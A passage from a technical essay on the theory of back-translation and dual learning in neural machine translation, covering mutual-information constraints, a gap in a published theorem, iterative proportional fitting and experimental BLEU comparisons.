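
$$\nabla J = \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{p_\theta(y)} \nabla p_\theta(y)$$

Once a model's average output matches real German, the ratio is 1 for every sentence. The gradient then reduces to that of the total probability, which is constant at 1, so $\nabla J = 0$. If a model became a perfect language model before it learned to use the English, this objective would not train it to start.

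The claim that a model trained on the monolingual objective would stop after the first stage is an inference from two results: the order of learning, measured in paired training, and the vanishing gradient, proved for an exact optimum. The inference applies most directly to training from scratch. Xu and colleagues added monolingual text only after their models had stopped improving on pairs, so these models already used the source, and the risk was that they would stop using it. Networks that Sennrich and colleagues trained on too many placeholder inputs did unlearn their dependence on the source.

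Even a model trained on pairs can rely heavily on its own output. When Voita and colleagues gave a model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence to continue, the source's share of the influence on its predictions dropped sharply at every later position, even when the beginning was a single token. Models trained on more pairs, up to 30 million, generally relied more on the source. This is consistent with scarce data encouraging memorising, which the experiment did not measure.

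### When the input is hardly worth using

In back-translation, how much the forward model can gain from its synthetic English input $\hat{x}$ depends on the reverse model. Xu and colleagues show that the forward model's average log-probability for the real German, given the synthetic English, equals

$$I(\hat{X};Y) - H(Y) - D$$

The first term is the mutual information between the real German and its synthetic English, and $D$ is a divergence that is zero for the best possible forward model. A model that ignores its input can score $-H(Y)$, so using the input can add at most $I(\hat{X};Y)$ to the score, however capable the forward model is.

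In the two-word example with "ja" and "nein", this gain shrinks much faster than the reverse model's accuracy:

| Reverse model is right | Largest gain from using the input |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 75% | 0.189 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

A reverse model that is right 60% of the time does better than chance, but its English carries only 3% as much information about the German as correct English would. Only inconsistent errors lose information. If the reverse model always turned "ja" into "no" and "nein" into "yes", its English would still carry the full bit, but the forward model would learn the wrong translations from it. Clumsy but consistent English, such as "The train has delay", can also keep all the information in the German.

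The bound on the gain is proved, but it is less certain that real models rely less on noisy inputs. Voita and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing 10% of the source tokens with random ones during training. Compared with a model trained normally, the source's share was lower when the model had to continue an unrelated sentence, but not noticeably different when it continued its own translation. Random tokens on the target side had a clearer effect, raising the source's share in both cases. So noise in one part of the input can shift a model's reliance to the other, though a noisy source did this only when the model was continuing an unrelated sentence. Random replacements also only crudely imitate the mistakes of a poor reverse model.

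Melis and colleagues describe another pressure from sampling. Training a latent-variable model involves drawing a value of the latent variable for each example. If the output depends on that value, the gradient varies from one draw to the next, and ignoring the variable removes this source of noise. Gradient training also tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the score. Melis and colleagues think these two effects together push models towards ignoring the variable. A sampled synthetic sentence plays a similar role in back-translation, but applying the argument to translation is conjecture.

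Iterative back-translation could make all of this worse. If the forward model relies less on its English input, its German carries less information about the English, and the reverse model then trains on that German. The reverse model's synthetic English may become less informative too, so the forward model would gain even less from using its input. The poor result that Bathla and colleagues got for Odia without any sentence pairs would fit this pattern, although a low translation score does not by itself show that a model is ignoring its input.

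## The mutual-information band and the dual reconstruction objective

The input-ignoring solution is among the best solutions of the monolingual objective, so ruling it out requires an extra constraint. Xu and colleagues propose allowing only models whose mutual information lies between a chosen minimum and maximum. They also define an objective, dual reconstruction, that rewards mutual information directly. They state a theorem that the best solutions of this objective still match the real distribution of text, but the theorem holds only under an additional condition that they don't state.

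### A minimum and a maximum

The constraint requires $I_{p_\theta}$, the mutual information between English sentences drawn from $q(x)$ and the German that the model produces from them, to be at least $I_{min}$ and at most $I_{max}$, two constants chosen in advance. Neither constant can be negative, and $I_{max}$ can't exceed the mutual information of the most informative coupling of the two languages.

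A coupling is a joint distribution over English and German sentences in which each English sentence $x$ has total probability $q(x)$ and each German sentence $y$ has total probability $p(y)$. Each coupling is one way of matching the two corpora. Every model that maximises the monolingual objective defines the coupling $q(x)\,p_\theta(y|x)$.

The constraint sets a minimum because a model with too little mutual information ignores the source. As written, it allows $I_{min} = 0$, which would admit such a model, so the minimum must be positive. A small positive minimum excludes little else. In the two-word example with "yes" and "no", a minimum of 0.02 bits would admit a translator that is right only 60% of the time.

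The band has a maximum because a model with too much mutual information would not be robust to noise in the source. Suppose the English corpus contains both "The train is late" and the typo "The train is lat". A good translator gives both the same German sentence, so you can't tell from the German which one it came from. A model with the highest possible mutual information would have to translate them differently.

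Xu and colleagues offer these reasons as intuition. They don't propose values for the two bounds or enforce the bounds during training. They estimate mutual information in trained models and argue from those estimates that training on sentence pairs alongside monolingual text already satisfies the constraint.

### How much mutual information is possible

According to Xu and colleagues, the largest mutual information that any coupling can reach is the smaller of the two entropies, $\min(H(q), H(p))$, but in general this is only an upper limit. Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (*On the Entropy of Couplings*, 2013) point out that mutual information equals the smaller entropy only if one variable completely determines the other, which may be impossible given the frequencies in $q$ and $p$.

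For example, let "yes" and "no" each make up half of the English, while "ja" makes up a third of the German and "nein" two thirds. The entropies are 1 bit and 0.918 bits. The most informative coupling pairs every "ja" with "yes", but "yes" is too frequent for "ja" alone, so some of it has to go with "nein":

| | ja | nein | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| no | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

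The entropy of the whole table is 1.459 bits, so the mutual information is $1 + 0.918 - 1.459 = 0.459$ bits, half of what the formula gives. The maximum always lies at an extreme point of the set of couplings (a table that is not a mixture of two other couplings), so only one other table needs checking. It pairs every "ja" with "no" and also gives 0.459 bits.

Xu and colleagues cite Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018), *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*, for their formula, but the bound in that paper is for a different problem. It limits the mutual information between a signal and the output of a noisy channel, given how often the best guess of the signal is wrong.

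There is probably no simple formula for the most informative coupling. Kovačević and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, even when one of the variables has only two values. A solution would also settle whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, which is a standard hard problem. *An Explicit Description of Extreme Points of the Set of Couplings* (2025) characterises all the candidates. An efficient algorithm by Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro (2019), in *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications*, always comes within 1 bit of the best coupling.

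For large corpora the error hardly matters. Suppose the corpora have $M$ and $N$ distinct sentences, all equally frequent within each corpus. If we cut a line into $M$ equal pieces and again into $N$ equal pieces, then pair the sentences whose pieces overlap, we get at most $M + N - 1$ pairs. The joint entropy is therefore less than 1 bit above the larger of the two entropies, and the mutual information is less than 1 bit below the smaller one. If the smaller corpus has 800,000 sentences, its entropy is 19.6 bits. Xu and colleagues use the formula only to argue that the band has plenty of room, and their proofs don't depend on it. The error would matter if someone used the formula to choose $I_{max}$ for a problem with few outputs.

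### Scoring a round trip

Dual reconstruction uses a forward model $p_\theta(y|x)$ from English to German and a reverse model $q_\phi(x|y)$ from German to English. It takes a real German sentence, such as "Der Zug hat Verspätung", and lets the reverse model translate it into English. The score is the log-probability that the forward model then gives to the original German. The same happens in the other direction with a real English sentence, and the objective is the sum of the two average scores:

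$$J_{dual} = J_1 + J_2$$

$$J_1 = \sum_y p(y) \sum_x q_\phi(x|y) \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

$$J_2 = \sum_x q(x) \sum_y p_\theta(y|x) \log q_\phi(x|y)$$

To see what $J_1$ rewards, write $q_\phi(x)$ for the overall distribution of the reverse model's English, and apply Bayes' rule to the reverse model. The result is the best possible guess at which German sentence lies behind a given piece of that English:

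$$Q(y|x) = \frac{q_\phi(x|y)\, p(y)}{q_\phi(x)}$$

The score of a single sentence then splits into three parts:

$$\log p_\theta(y|x) = \log \frac{q_\phi(x|y)}{q_\phi(x)} + \log p(y) + \log \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{Q(y|x)}$$

Averaged over real German and its English translations, the first part is the mutual information of the reverse model, $I_{q_\phi}$, and the second is $-H(p)$. The third is minus a divergence, which is zero when the forward model equals $Q$. This gives the formula that earlier limited what a forward model can gain from synthetic input:

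$$J_1 = I_{q_\phi} - H(p) - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(x|y)\,p(y) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x)\,q_\phi(x)\big)$$

By the same steps, $J_2$ is $I_{p_\theta} - H(q)$ minus a divergence that is zero when the reverse model is the Bayes inverse of the forward one. Neither divergence can be negative, and the band keeps both mutual informations at or below $I_{max}$, so

$$J_{dual} \le 2 I_{max} - H(q) - H(p)$$

Some pair of models always reaches this limit. Mutual information varies continuously over the couplings, from zero when the two languages are independent up to its maximum, so some coupling has mutual information of exactly $I_{max}$. If both models take their conditional probabilities from that coupling, each is the Bayes inverse of the other and both divergences are zero.

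In the two-word example with equal frequencies, let both models be right with probability $a$. Each is then the other's Bayes inverse, and the objective is twice the mutual information minus 2 bits:

| $a$ | Behaviour | Marginal likelihood | Mutual information | Dual reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ignores the input | −1 bit | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| 0.9 | right 90% of the time | −1 bit | 0.531 bits | −0.938 bits |
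| 1 | always right | −1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 | always swaps the two words | −1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The marginal likelihood is the same in every row. Dual reconstruction separates the input-ignoring model from the rest and ranks it lowest among pairs of models that agree with each other. It doesn't distinguish the correct translator from the swapper, because when one model swaps a word, the other swaps it back.

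The two objectives therefore need different limits of the band. Marginal likelihood does not depend on mutual information, so it needs the minimum to exclude the solution that ignores the input. Dual reconstruction drives mutual information up to $I_{max}$, so only the maximum has any effect. The choice of $I_{max}$ still matters, because at $I_{max} = 0$ the best pair of models would both ignore their inputs.

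### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues assumes that the models have enough capacity and stay within the band. It states that at every global optimum of dual reconstruction, both models have mutual information $I_{max}$, the forward model's German has the real distribution $p(y)$, and the reverse model's English has the real distribution $q(x)$. If the theorem holds, every such optimum also maximises the marginal likelihood.

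The part about mutual information follows from the bound. For the distributions, the proof takes the two conditions that make each model the Bayes inverse of the other, multiplies them together and cancels $p_\theta(y|x)\,q_\phi(x|y)$ from both sides. That leaves

$$p(y)\,q(x) = p_\theta(y)\,q_\phi(x)$$

for every pair of sentences, and summing over $x$ gives $p_\theta(y) = p(y)$. But cancelling is valid only where neither factor is zero, and without that condition there is a counterexample. Suppose "yes" and "ja" each have a frequency of 70%, and both models always swap the words. Every round trip succeeds, so $J_{dual} = 0$, the highest possible value. The mutual information of both models is 0.881 bits, which is also the maximum over couplings, so the band can admit them. Yet the forward model produces "ja" only 30% of the time. The marginal likelihood, as shown earlier, does penalise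 the swapper at these frequencies.

The theorem does hold if every probability is positive, as in ordinary neural translation models, whose output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Such a model can't reach the optimum in this example, but it can come arbitrarily close to the swapper, with a score arbitrarily close to the best. So with $I_{max}$ at its largest possible value, the objective gives almost no reason to prefer the correct translator. At a lower setting, such as 0.8 bits, the swapper is outside the band, so the problem disappears from this example.

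Besides its role in the argument about noise, the maximum can make the best-scoring models match the corpus frequencies. In the earlier example, "yes" has a frequency of a half and "ja" a third. With $I_{max}$ at 0.459 bits, the best possible score is −1 bit, and models that reach it with positive probabilities produce the right share of "ja". Without a maximum, two models that always translate "yes" as "ja" and "no" as "nein", and back, score 0, but they produce "ja" half the time, although it makes up only a third of the real German. Dual reconstruction without the maximum therefore rewards perfect recovery over matching the corpus. That may even be an advantage here, since the higher-scoring models translate correctly and the mismatch lies in the corpora. But it also means that the two objectives share an optimum only under a constraint that nobody imposes in practice.

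### Blocked gradients and policy gradients

Gradient methods can't optimise dual reconstruction directly. In $J_1$, the forward model's parameters $\theta$ affect the score smoothly, but the reverse model's parameters $\phi$ affect the score only through the English sentence it produces. Choosing a sentence is a discrete step, which has no derivative.

Iterative back-translation treats the synthetic English as fixed data. It updates only the forward model on $J_1$ and only the reverse model on $J_2$, dropping the gradients $\nabla_\phi J_1$ and $\nabla_\theta J_2$. Xu and colleagues describe this as assuming that the dropped gradients are negligible.

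The information term in $J_1$, $I_{q_\phi}$, depends only on the reverse model, which $J_1$ doesn't update in this scheme. The forward model can improve $J_1$ only by reducing the divergence, which it does by becoming a better inverse of the reverse model. The roles are exchanged in $J_2$, so neither update follows the part of the gradient that raises mutual information.

The two-word example puts a number on this. Let the forward model be right with probability $a$ and the reverse model with probability $b$. Then

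$$J_{dual} = b \log a + (1-b)\log(1-a) + a \log b + (1-a)\log(1-b)$$

where the first two terms are $J_1$. The gradient of $J_1$ with respect to $a$ is zero once $a = b$, so back-translation stops as soon as the two models agree. The gradient that it drops is $\log \frac{b}{1-b}$. When both models are right 90% of the time, this is 3.17 bits per unit of $a$ and points towards the correct translator, so it is far from negligible. At 50% it is zero as well, so even the complete gradient vanishes at the input-ignoring solution. With the complete gradient, however, the slightest shared tendency would grow, either towards correct translation or towards swapping. With the blocked gradient it would stay as it is.

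Dual learning estimates the missing gradient. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, present it as a game between two agents, each of whom knows only one language. In their English and French experiments, one turn works like this:

1. The forward model translates an English sentence $s$ into French, and beam search supplies its two best candidates.
2. A French language model, trained in advance, scores how natural each candidate is. Call this log-probability $r_1$.
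3. The reverse model gives a log-probability $r_2$ to recovering $s$ from the candidate.
4. The total reward is $r = 0.005\, r_1 + 0.995\, r_2$.
5. The reverse model takes an ordinary gradient step to make $s$ more probable given the candidate. The forward model moves along the gradient of its own log-probability for the candidate, multiplied by $r$.

The forward model's update is a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. Its average over random samples equals the gradient of the expected reward, even though the reward has no derivative with respect to the translation. The next turn starts from a French sentence.

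In practice the estimate was rough, because the formula is exact only for random samples and Xia and colleagues used beam search. They did so because random samples gave very variable gradients and sometimes unreasonable translations. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference on average with random samples, but it does with a fixed pair of candidates. Both rewards are logarithms of probabilities, and therefore negative, so the published update makes both candidates less probable, pushing harder against the one with the worse reward. The step size for this update was 0.0002, against 0.02 for the reconstructing model, though the smaller step is also multiplied by the reward.

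Xu and colleagues conclude that iterative back-translation approximates dual reconstruction more closely than dual learning does. This is doubtful as a claim about the gradients, since back-translation leaves out the part that raises mutual information. Their preference has better practical support, because the policy gradient failed to lower the reconstruction loss in their experiments. They also point out that other training signals can raise mutual information instead, such as sentence pairs or, in unsupervised translation, denoising, in which a model learns to restore a sentence from a corrupted copy. Xia and colleagues also relied on sentence pairs. They started from models trained on pairs, filled half of each batch with pairs at first, and gradually phased them out.

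The two methods also differ in the language-model reward $r_1$. Xu and colleagues call it redundant because, by Theorem 1, the optimum already has the right distribution of German. That conclusion depends on the theorem's extra condition. In the counterexample with 70% frequencies, the correct translator and the swapper get equal reconstruction scores, but the language model scores the correct translator at −0.88 bits and the swapper at −1.37 bits. So the reward can provide information that reconstruction lacks, though only about frequencies.

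### Back-translation as table rescaling

Below, we deduce from the definitions where iterative back-translation ends up if the blocked gradients never raise mutual information. The result is not a theorem from the translation literature. We assume that there are no sentence pairs, that both models fit their training data perfectly and translate by sampling, and that each model trains to completion before the other takes its turn. Cotterell and Kreutzer describe almost the same loop in their wake-sleep account, except that they add real pairs at both steps.

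Arrange the probabilities in a table with a row for each English sentence and a column for each German one.

1. The forward model translates real English. This fills the table with $A(x,y) = q(x)\,p_\theta(y|x)$, whose row totals are the English frequencies.
2. The reverse model trains on these pairs and learns $q_\phi(x|y) = A(x,y)/A(y)$, where $A(y)$ is the total of column $y$.
3. The reverse model translates real German. The new table is $B(x,y) = p(y)\,A(x,y)/A(y)$. This is the old table with each column multiplied by a constant, so that its total becomes the real frequency of that German sentence.
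4. The forward model trains on $B$ and translates real English again, which multiplies each row by a constant and restores the English frequencies.

The loop thus corrects the column totals and the row totals in turn. Statisticians know this procedure as iterative proportional fitting or Sinkhorn's algorithm, and Kojadinovic and Martini (2023), in *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports*, trace it to a 1937 method for calculating telephone traffic. It has a property that decides the matter here, which is that it preserves odds ratios. For two English and two German sentences, the odds ratio is

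$$\frac{A(x_1,y_1)\,A(x_2,y_2)}{A(x_1,y_2)\,A(x_2,y_1)}$$

Multiplying a row or column by a constant leaves every odds ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels wherever it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In a table of positive numbers, English and German are independent exactly when every odds ratio is 1. So if the forward model ignores its input at the start, it still ignores it after every round.

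Take frequencies of 70% for "yes" and "ja" again, and start with a forward model that is right 60% of the time for either word:

| Table | yes, ja | yes, nein | no, ja | no, nein | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.420 | 0.280 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 2.25 |
| German totals corrected | 0.544 | 0.183 | 0.156 | 0.117 | 2.25 |
| English totals corrected | 0.524 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.129 | 2.25 |
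| Limit | 0.527 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.127 | 2.25 |

The share of correct translations rises from 60% to 65% because the model now produces "ja" as often as real German does. But it hasn't learned more about which word goes with which, and its mutual information falls slightly, from 0.024 to 0.022 bits. A model that starts by producing "ja" half the time for either input has the table 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Correcting the German totals gives 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. The row totals are already right, so after one round the model produces "ja" 70% of the time for either input and stops changing. If each word had a frequency of 50%, even the first model wouldn't change, because its totals would be right from the start.

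If the starting table has no zeros, the procedure converges, and Kojadinovic and Martini give the limit as the coupling with the smallest divergence from that table. Every coupling is a possible end point, because a table with the right totals needs no correction. The couplings are also the solutions that maximise the marginal likelihood, so idealised back-translation reaches the maximum-likelihood solution nearest to where it started. It doesn't then move towards the best solution of dual reconstruction.

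The loop doesn't make a model start ignoring its input either, because an odds ratio other than 1 never becomes 1. If repeated back-translation gradually weakens the link between source and translation, the cause must be something the idealisation leaves out, such as imperfect training or limited capacity.

Zeros in the starting table can prevent convergence. Brossard and Leuridan (2016), in *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices*, show that the procedure alternates between two limits if no coupling fits the pattern of zeros. This happens with a perfect translator when the two corpora have different frequencies. If "yes" makes up 50% of the English and "ja" 60% of the German, the probabilities of the pairs "yes, ja" and "no, nein" alternate forever between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4). The models don't change, and both still translate perfectly.

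Research on generative models of images offers a close parallel. In *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge with Applications to Score-Based Generative Modeling*, De Bortoli, Heng and colleagues (2021) train one model to turn data gradually into noise and another to turn noise into data. Each model trains on samples from the other, and they prove that the exact version of this procedure is iterative proportional fitting. The result depends on the starting point here too, but they deliberately start from a random process that moves points only gradually, so the final coupling tends to pair nearby points. They also remark that training both networks at once would lead to some coupling, though not necessarily the nearest, which is relevant to versions of back-translation that switch direction after every batch. The connection extends to unpaired translation between kinds of images, where Kholkin, Ksenofontov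 and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion & Adversarial Schrödinger Bridges via Iterative Proportional Markovian Fitting*, find that alternating between directions is crucial for stable training.

### Why real systems are less bound to their start

Adding even a few real sentence pairs stops the models from continuing to ignore their input. In the two-word example with equal frequencies, suppose a tenth of the training data at each step is real pairs. If one model is right with probability $a$, the model that trains on its output is right with probability $0.9a + 0.1$. The error rate falls by a tenth at every step, so two models that start out ignoring their input are right 94% of the time after ten rounds (twenty steps).

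Real back-translation also differs from the idealisation when it runs without pairs. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020), in *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?*, started it from six English-German systems, including a commercial one with hand-written rules, statistical and neural systems trained on pairs, and one trained without any. The new models saw no real pairs and trained for 60 rounds on a million synthetic sentences each. Over the first 30 rounds, their own translations gradually replaced those of the starting system. The six results became much more alike in wording and quality, when they should have stayed far apart if the starting system determined the outcome. The strongest starting system even got worse. For German to English, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 5.6 to 1.7 BLEU.

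The real systems differ from the idealised model in two ways that could explain this. First, a neural network can't treat every cell of the table separately. What it learns about a word in one sentence affects how it translates that word everywhere, so a consistent tendency can outweigh scattered errors. Second, the systems produced half of their synthetic sentences by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each position. In the two-word example, greedy decoding turns a model that is right 60% of the time into one that is always right, and raises the mutual information from 0.029 bits to 1 bit. It would also turn a model that is right 40% of the time into one that always swaps the two words.

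Neither departure helps a model that ignores its input completely. Whether it samples or decodes greedily, its German output is independent of the English input, so the reverse model has nothing to learn from the pairs except chance correlations in a finite sample. Artetxe and colleagues didn't test starting from such a model, since all six of their systems could already translate to some degree.

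## How dependence on the input is measured, and what translation experiments found

Keeping a model inside a mutual-information band, or checking whether it is inside one, requires measuring its mutual information. In the two-word example, this takes a line of arithmetic. Real sentences have too many possible inputs and outputs to sum over, so people estimate mutual information from samples. The limits of those estimates affect what the translation experiments can show.

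### Picking the source from a list

Take $N$ English sentences $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and let the model translate each one into German, giving $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Then compare the probability of each German sentence given its own source with its average probability given all $N$ sources:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i|x_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_\theta(y_i|x_j)}$$

The average in the denominator approximates $p_\theta(y_i)$. A model that ignores its input gives $y_i$ the same probability for every source, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole et al., 2019) gives this formula as a lower bound, meaning that its expected value never exceeds the true mutual information if the sources are independent random draws.

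The estimate can't exceed $\log N$ either. The denominator includes the sentence's own source, so it is at least $p_\theta(y_i|x_i)/N$, and the ratio is at most $N$. A rearrangement from *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) makes the ceiling visible:

$$\hat{I} = \log N - \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_\theta(y_i|x_j)}{p_\theta(y_i|x_i)}\Big)$$

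The part after the minus sign is never negative, and it is close to zero when no other source on the list could plausibly have led to $y_i$. So the estimate measures how well someone could pick the source of each translation from a list of $N$ candidates. Once the choice is certain, the estimate doesn't rise even if the translation reveals more about its source. With 3,000 sources, the estimate can't exceed 8.0 nats, or 11.6 bits. Measuring 100 bits this way would take $2^{100}$ sources, or about $10^{30}$.

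Sometimes the mutual information itself has an upper limit. In Xu and colleagues' Turkish-English experiments, $q(x)$ is uniform over 800,000 different sentences, so the true value can't exceed 13.6 nats. One could also compute $p_\theta(y)$ exactly by scoring every translation under all 800,000 sources, though this would take a lot of computation.

The ceiling matters mainly at the upper end of the band. An estimate of 8 nats is good evidence that a model exceeds a minimum of 2 nats. But a lower bound can't show that a model stays below $I_{max}$, because the true value could be much higher.

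### What a sample can guarantee

The difficulty is not specific to this formula, as McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ sample pairs and returns a number that, whatever distribution the pairs come from, is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. If $N$ is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the number is no more than

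$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

That is 21 nats (30 bits) for 3,000 pairs and 33 nats (47 bits) for a million. A procedure would need about 30 trillion pairs to guarantee 97 bits.

The proof relies on the fact that even a large sample may contain no repeats if each item is rare. Suppose the $N$ German sentences in a sample are all different. This could happen because German has an unlimited supply of sentences, but it would also happen more than 99% of the time if the sentences were drawn at random from a list of $67N^2$ equally likely ones, whose entropy is only $2 \ln N + 4.2$ nats. We can't tell from the sample which is the case. Since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the German, a bound that has to be right in both cases can't be higher than the entropy of the list.

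Obtaining larger estimates therefore requires either making assumptions about the distribution or giving up the guarantee, and McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee. Since mutual information is $H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, they fit a language model to the outputs and a translation model to the pairs, then subtract the translation model's loss from the language model's. Each loss is an ordinary average and converges quickly even when the entropy is large. But each is an upper bound on an entropy, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

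In a test on correlated Gaussian variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, this estimator gave 104.2 nats. An estimator that picks from a list, using batches of 128, gave 4.85 nats, which is $\ln 128$. For English-German sentence pairs, the new estimator gave 54.7 bits. After the researchers shuffled the pairs to make the two sides independent, it gave −2.6 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so this estimate was off by at least 2.6 bits. That error is small compared with 54.7 bits, but too large to detect a mutual information of 1 bit. McAllester (2018), in *Information Theoretic Co-Training*, had already warned that the difference between two large entropies is numerically unstable.

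Researchers have since tried other ways to estimate large values of mutual information. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives a protocol for small samples of continuous data, such as images and neural recordings. To use it on text, one would first have to turn the sentences into vectors. INFO-SEDD, which Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi present in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026), works on the tokens directly. It masks the tokens of a text at random until all are masked, and trains a network to reverse the process. In one version, the estimate comes from how much the network's predictions for one text change when it is also given the other text.

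On artificial sequences with a known mutual information of 50, INFO-SEDD averaged 47.8, the best competing method reached 32.6 and the others stayed below 20. All were trained on 100,000 samples. The true value is unknown for real text, so Foresti and colleagues tested consistency instead. They paired each machine-written summary with its own article with probability $\rho$ and with a random article otherwise, so that mutual information should rise roughly in proportion to $\rho$. INFO-SEDD's estimates matched this expected rise more closely than those of the alternatives.

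These results don't contradict the theorem, because INFO-SEDD's error bound depends on how accurately the network has learned the probabilities, and no sample can guarantee that accuracy without further assumptions. The bound also grows with sequence length times vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the product is 640,000, so the network's error would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful for text.

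### Cross-mutual information

With sentence pairs to test on, there is a simpler measure. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, define cross-mutual information as the loss of a language model on the target sentences minus the loss of a translation model on the same sentences:

$$\mathrm{XMI}(X \to Y) = H_{LM}(Y) - H_{MT}(Y|X)$$

McAllester and Stratos use the same subtraction to estimate how much information the two languages share, while Bugliarello and colleagues use it to measure how much of that information a particular system uses.

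The translation experiments used 40 systems, trained to translate between English and 20 other European languages on 190,733 sentences from the European Parliament that were available in all 21 languages. Encoding an English test sentence took an average of 154.2 bits with the language model, which did not see the source, and 57.3 bits with the translation models, which did. The source therefore reduced the average by 96.9 bits. For translation out of English, the average reduction was 102.1 bits. For German, the reductions were 96.5 bits into English and 104.0 bits out of it.

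Unlike true mutual information, cross-mutual information is not the same in both directions, because it compares two separately trained models, and the language model need not equal the translation model averaged over its inputs. Cross-mutual information can therefore be positive even if the translation model ignores its input, provided that model has learned German better than the separate language model. To reduce this risk, Bugliarello and colleagues gave the language model the same architecture as the translation model's decoder and trained it on the same sentences.

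### Removing or shuffling the input

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to score one model twice, with and without the input. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, do this for the sentences that precede the one to be translated. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", the German for "it" should be "sie", because "Kirche" is feminine, but the second sentence alone doesn't reveal this. If $C$ is the context, their measure is the average of

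$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y|x, C)}{p_\theta(y|x)}$$

over a test set of real translations.

A model that always had an input during training may do badly without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Fernandes and colleagues therefore varied the amount of context during training, so that the model could translate with or without it. They found that models did not necessarily use the context available to them. The first preceding sentence helped most. Further ones added little, and on the source side they could even make context less useful. A larger model pretrained on 82 million sentence pairs made hardly any use of source-side context, though it did use the preceding German sentences.

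Randomly masking words of the current source sentence during training made the model rely more on context at test time, when no words were masked. The effect grew with the number of words masked. Similarly, Voita and colleagues found that random tokens on the target side made a model rely more on the source.

Shuffling the inputs is an alternative to removing them. It pairs each German test sentence with the English source of another sentence and measures how far the German sentence's log-probability falls. Every input is still an ordinary English sentence, and only the pairing is wrong. If the model ignores its input, the log-probability does not change.

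In the two-word example with equal frequencies, where the model is right with probability $a$, the three measures are:

| $a$ | Mutual information | Cross-mutual information | Fall in log-probability after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.848 bits | 1.585 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.531 bits | −2.322 bits | −1.585 bits |

All three measures are zero for the model that ignores its input. Mutual information doesn't distinguish a model that is usually right from one that usually swaps the words. The other two do, because they use correct translations, so they are better tests of a translator, but only where such translations exist. They also measure different things, even for the model that is usually right, so their values can't be substituted for the limits of a mutual-information band.

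### Back-translation against dual learning

Xu and colleagues compared back-translation and dual learning in three settings:

- Turkish and English news, with 0.2 million sentence pairs and 0.8 million monolingual sentences.
- German and English news, with 4.5 million pairs and 5 million monolingual sentences.
- German and English talks, with the same 4.5 million news pairs and 0.5 million monolingual sentences from TED talks, to see whether unpaired text helps a system adapt to a new subject area.

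All the models started from a baseline trained on pairs until it stopped improving, and then trained on a mixture of pairs and monolingual text. Iterative back-translation came in two versions. One translated the whole monolingual corpus before each of up to three rounds of training, the first of which is ordinary back-translation. The other translated each batch as needed. Dual learning also worked batch by batch, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.5 on the language-model reward.

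The table gives BLEU averaged over the test sets, with total training time on a single graphics card:

| Method | Turkish to English | English to Turkish | Hours | German to English | English to German | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.55 | 10.68 | 8 | 31.43 | 29.06 | 27 |
| One round | 16.40 | 14.03 | 86 | 32.09 | 29.78 | 439 |
| Two rounds | 19.38 | 13.74 | 162 | 33.05 | 30.00 | 851 |
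| Three rounds | 18.89 | 13.99 | 238 | 32.89 | 29.88 | 1,262 |
| Batch by batch | 17.63 | 12.87 | 161 | 32.28 | 29.46 | 94 |
| Dual learning, weight 0 | 17.54 | 13.04 | 313 | 32.12 | 29.18 | 128 |
| Dual learning, weight 0.1 | 17.36 | 12.69 | 258 | 31.99 | 29.29 | 93 |
| Dual learning, weight 0.5 | 17.85 | 13.42 | 421 | 32.30 | 29.37 | 152 |

Every method beat the baseline. English to Turkish improved by 3.4 points in the first round, so the Turkish-to-English model had much better synthetic Turkish to train on in the second. Turkish to English then gained 3 points, the largest improvement after the first round. The third round produced no further gains.

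For talks, the baseline scored 26.04 into English and 23.71 into German. The best results from whole-corpus back-translation were 27.82 and 24.95, and the best from dual learning were 26.71 and 24.68.

The best whole-corpus model beat the best dual-learning model in all six directions, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. It needed less than half the time for Turkish but more than five times as long for German. When both methods worked batch by batch, the advantage disappeared, and dual learning with a weight of 0.5 was ahead in four directions and behind in two, mostly by small margins. The whole-corpus model's gains seem to come more from translating the whole corpus and training to completion in each round than from the difference between the two objectives.

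### Policy gradients and the language-model reward

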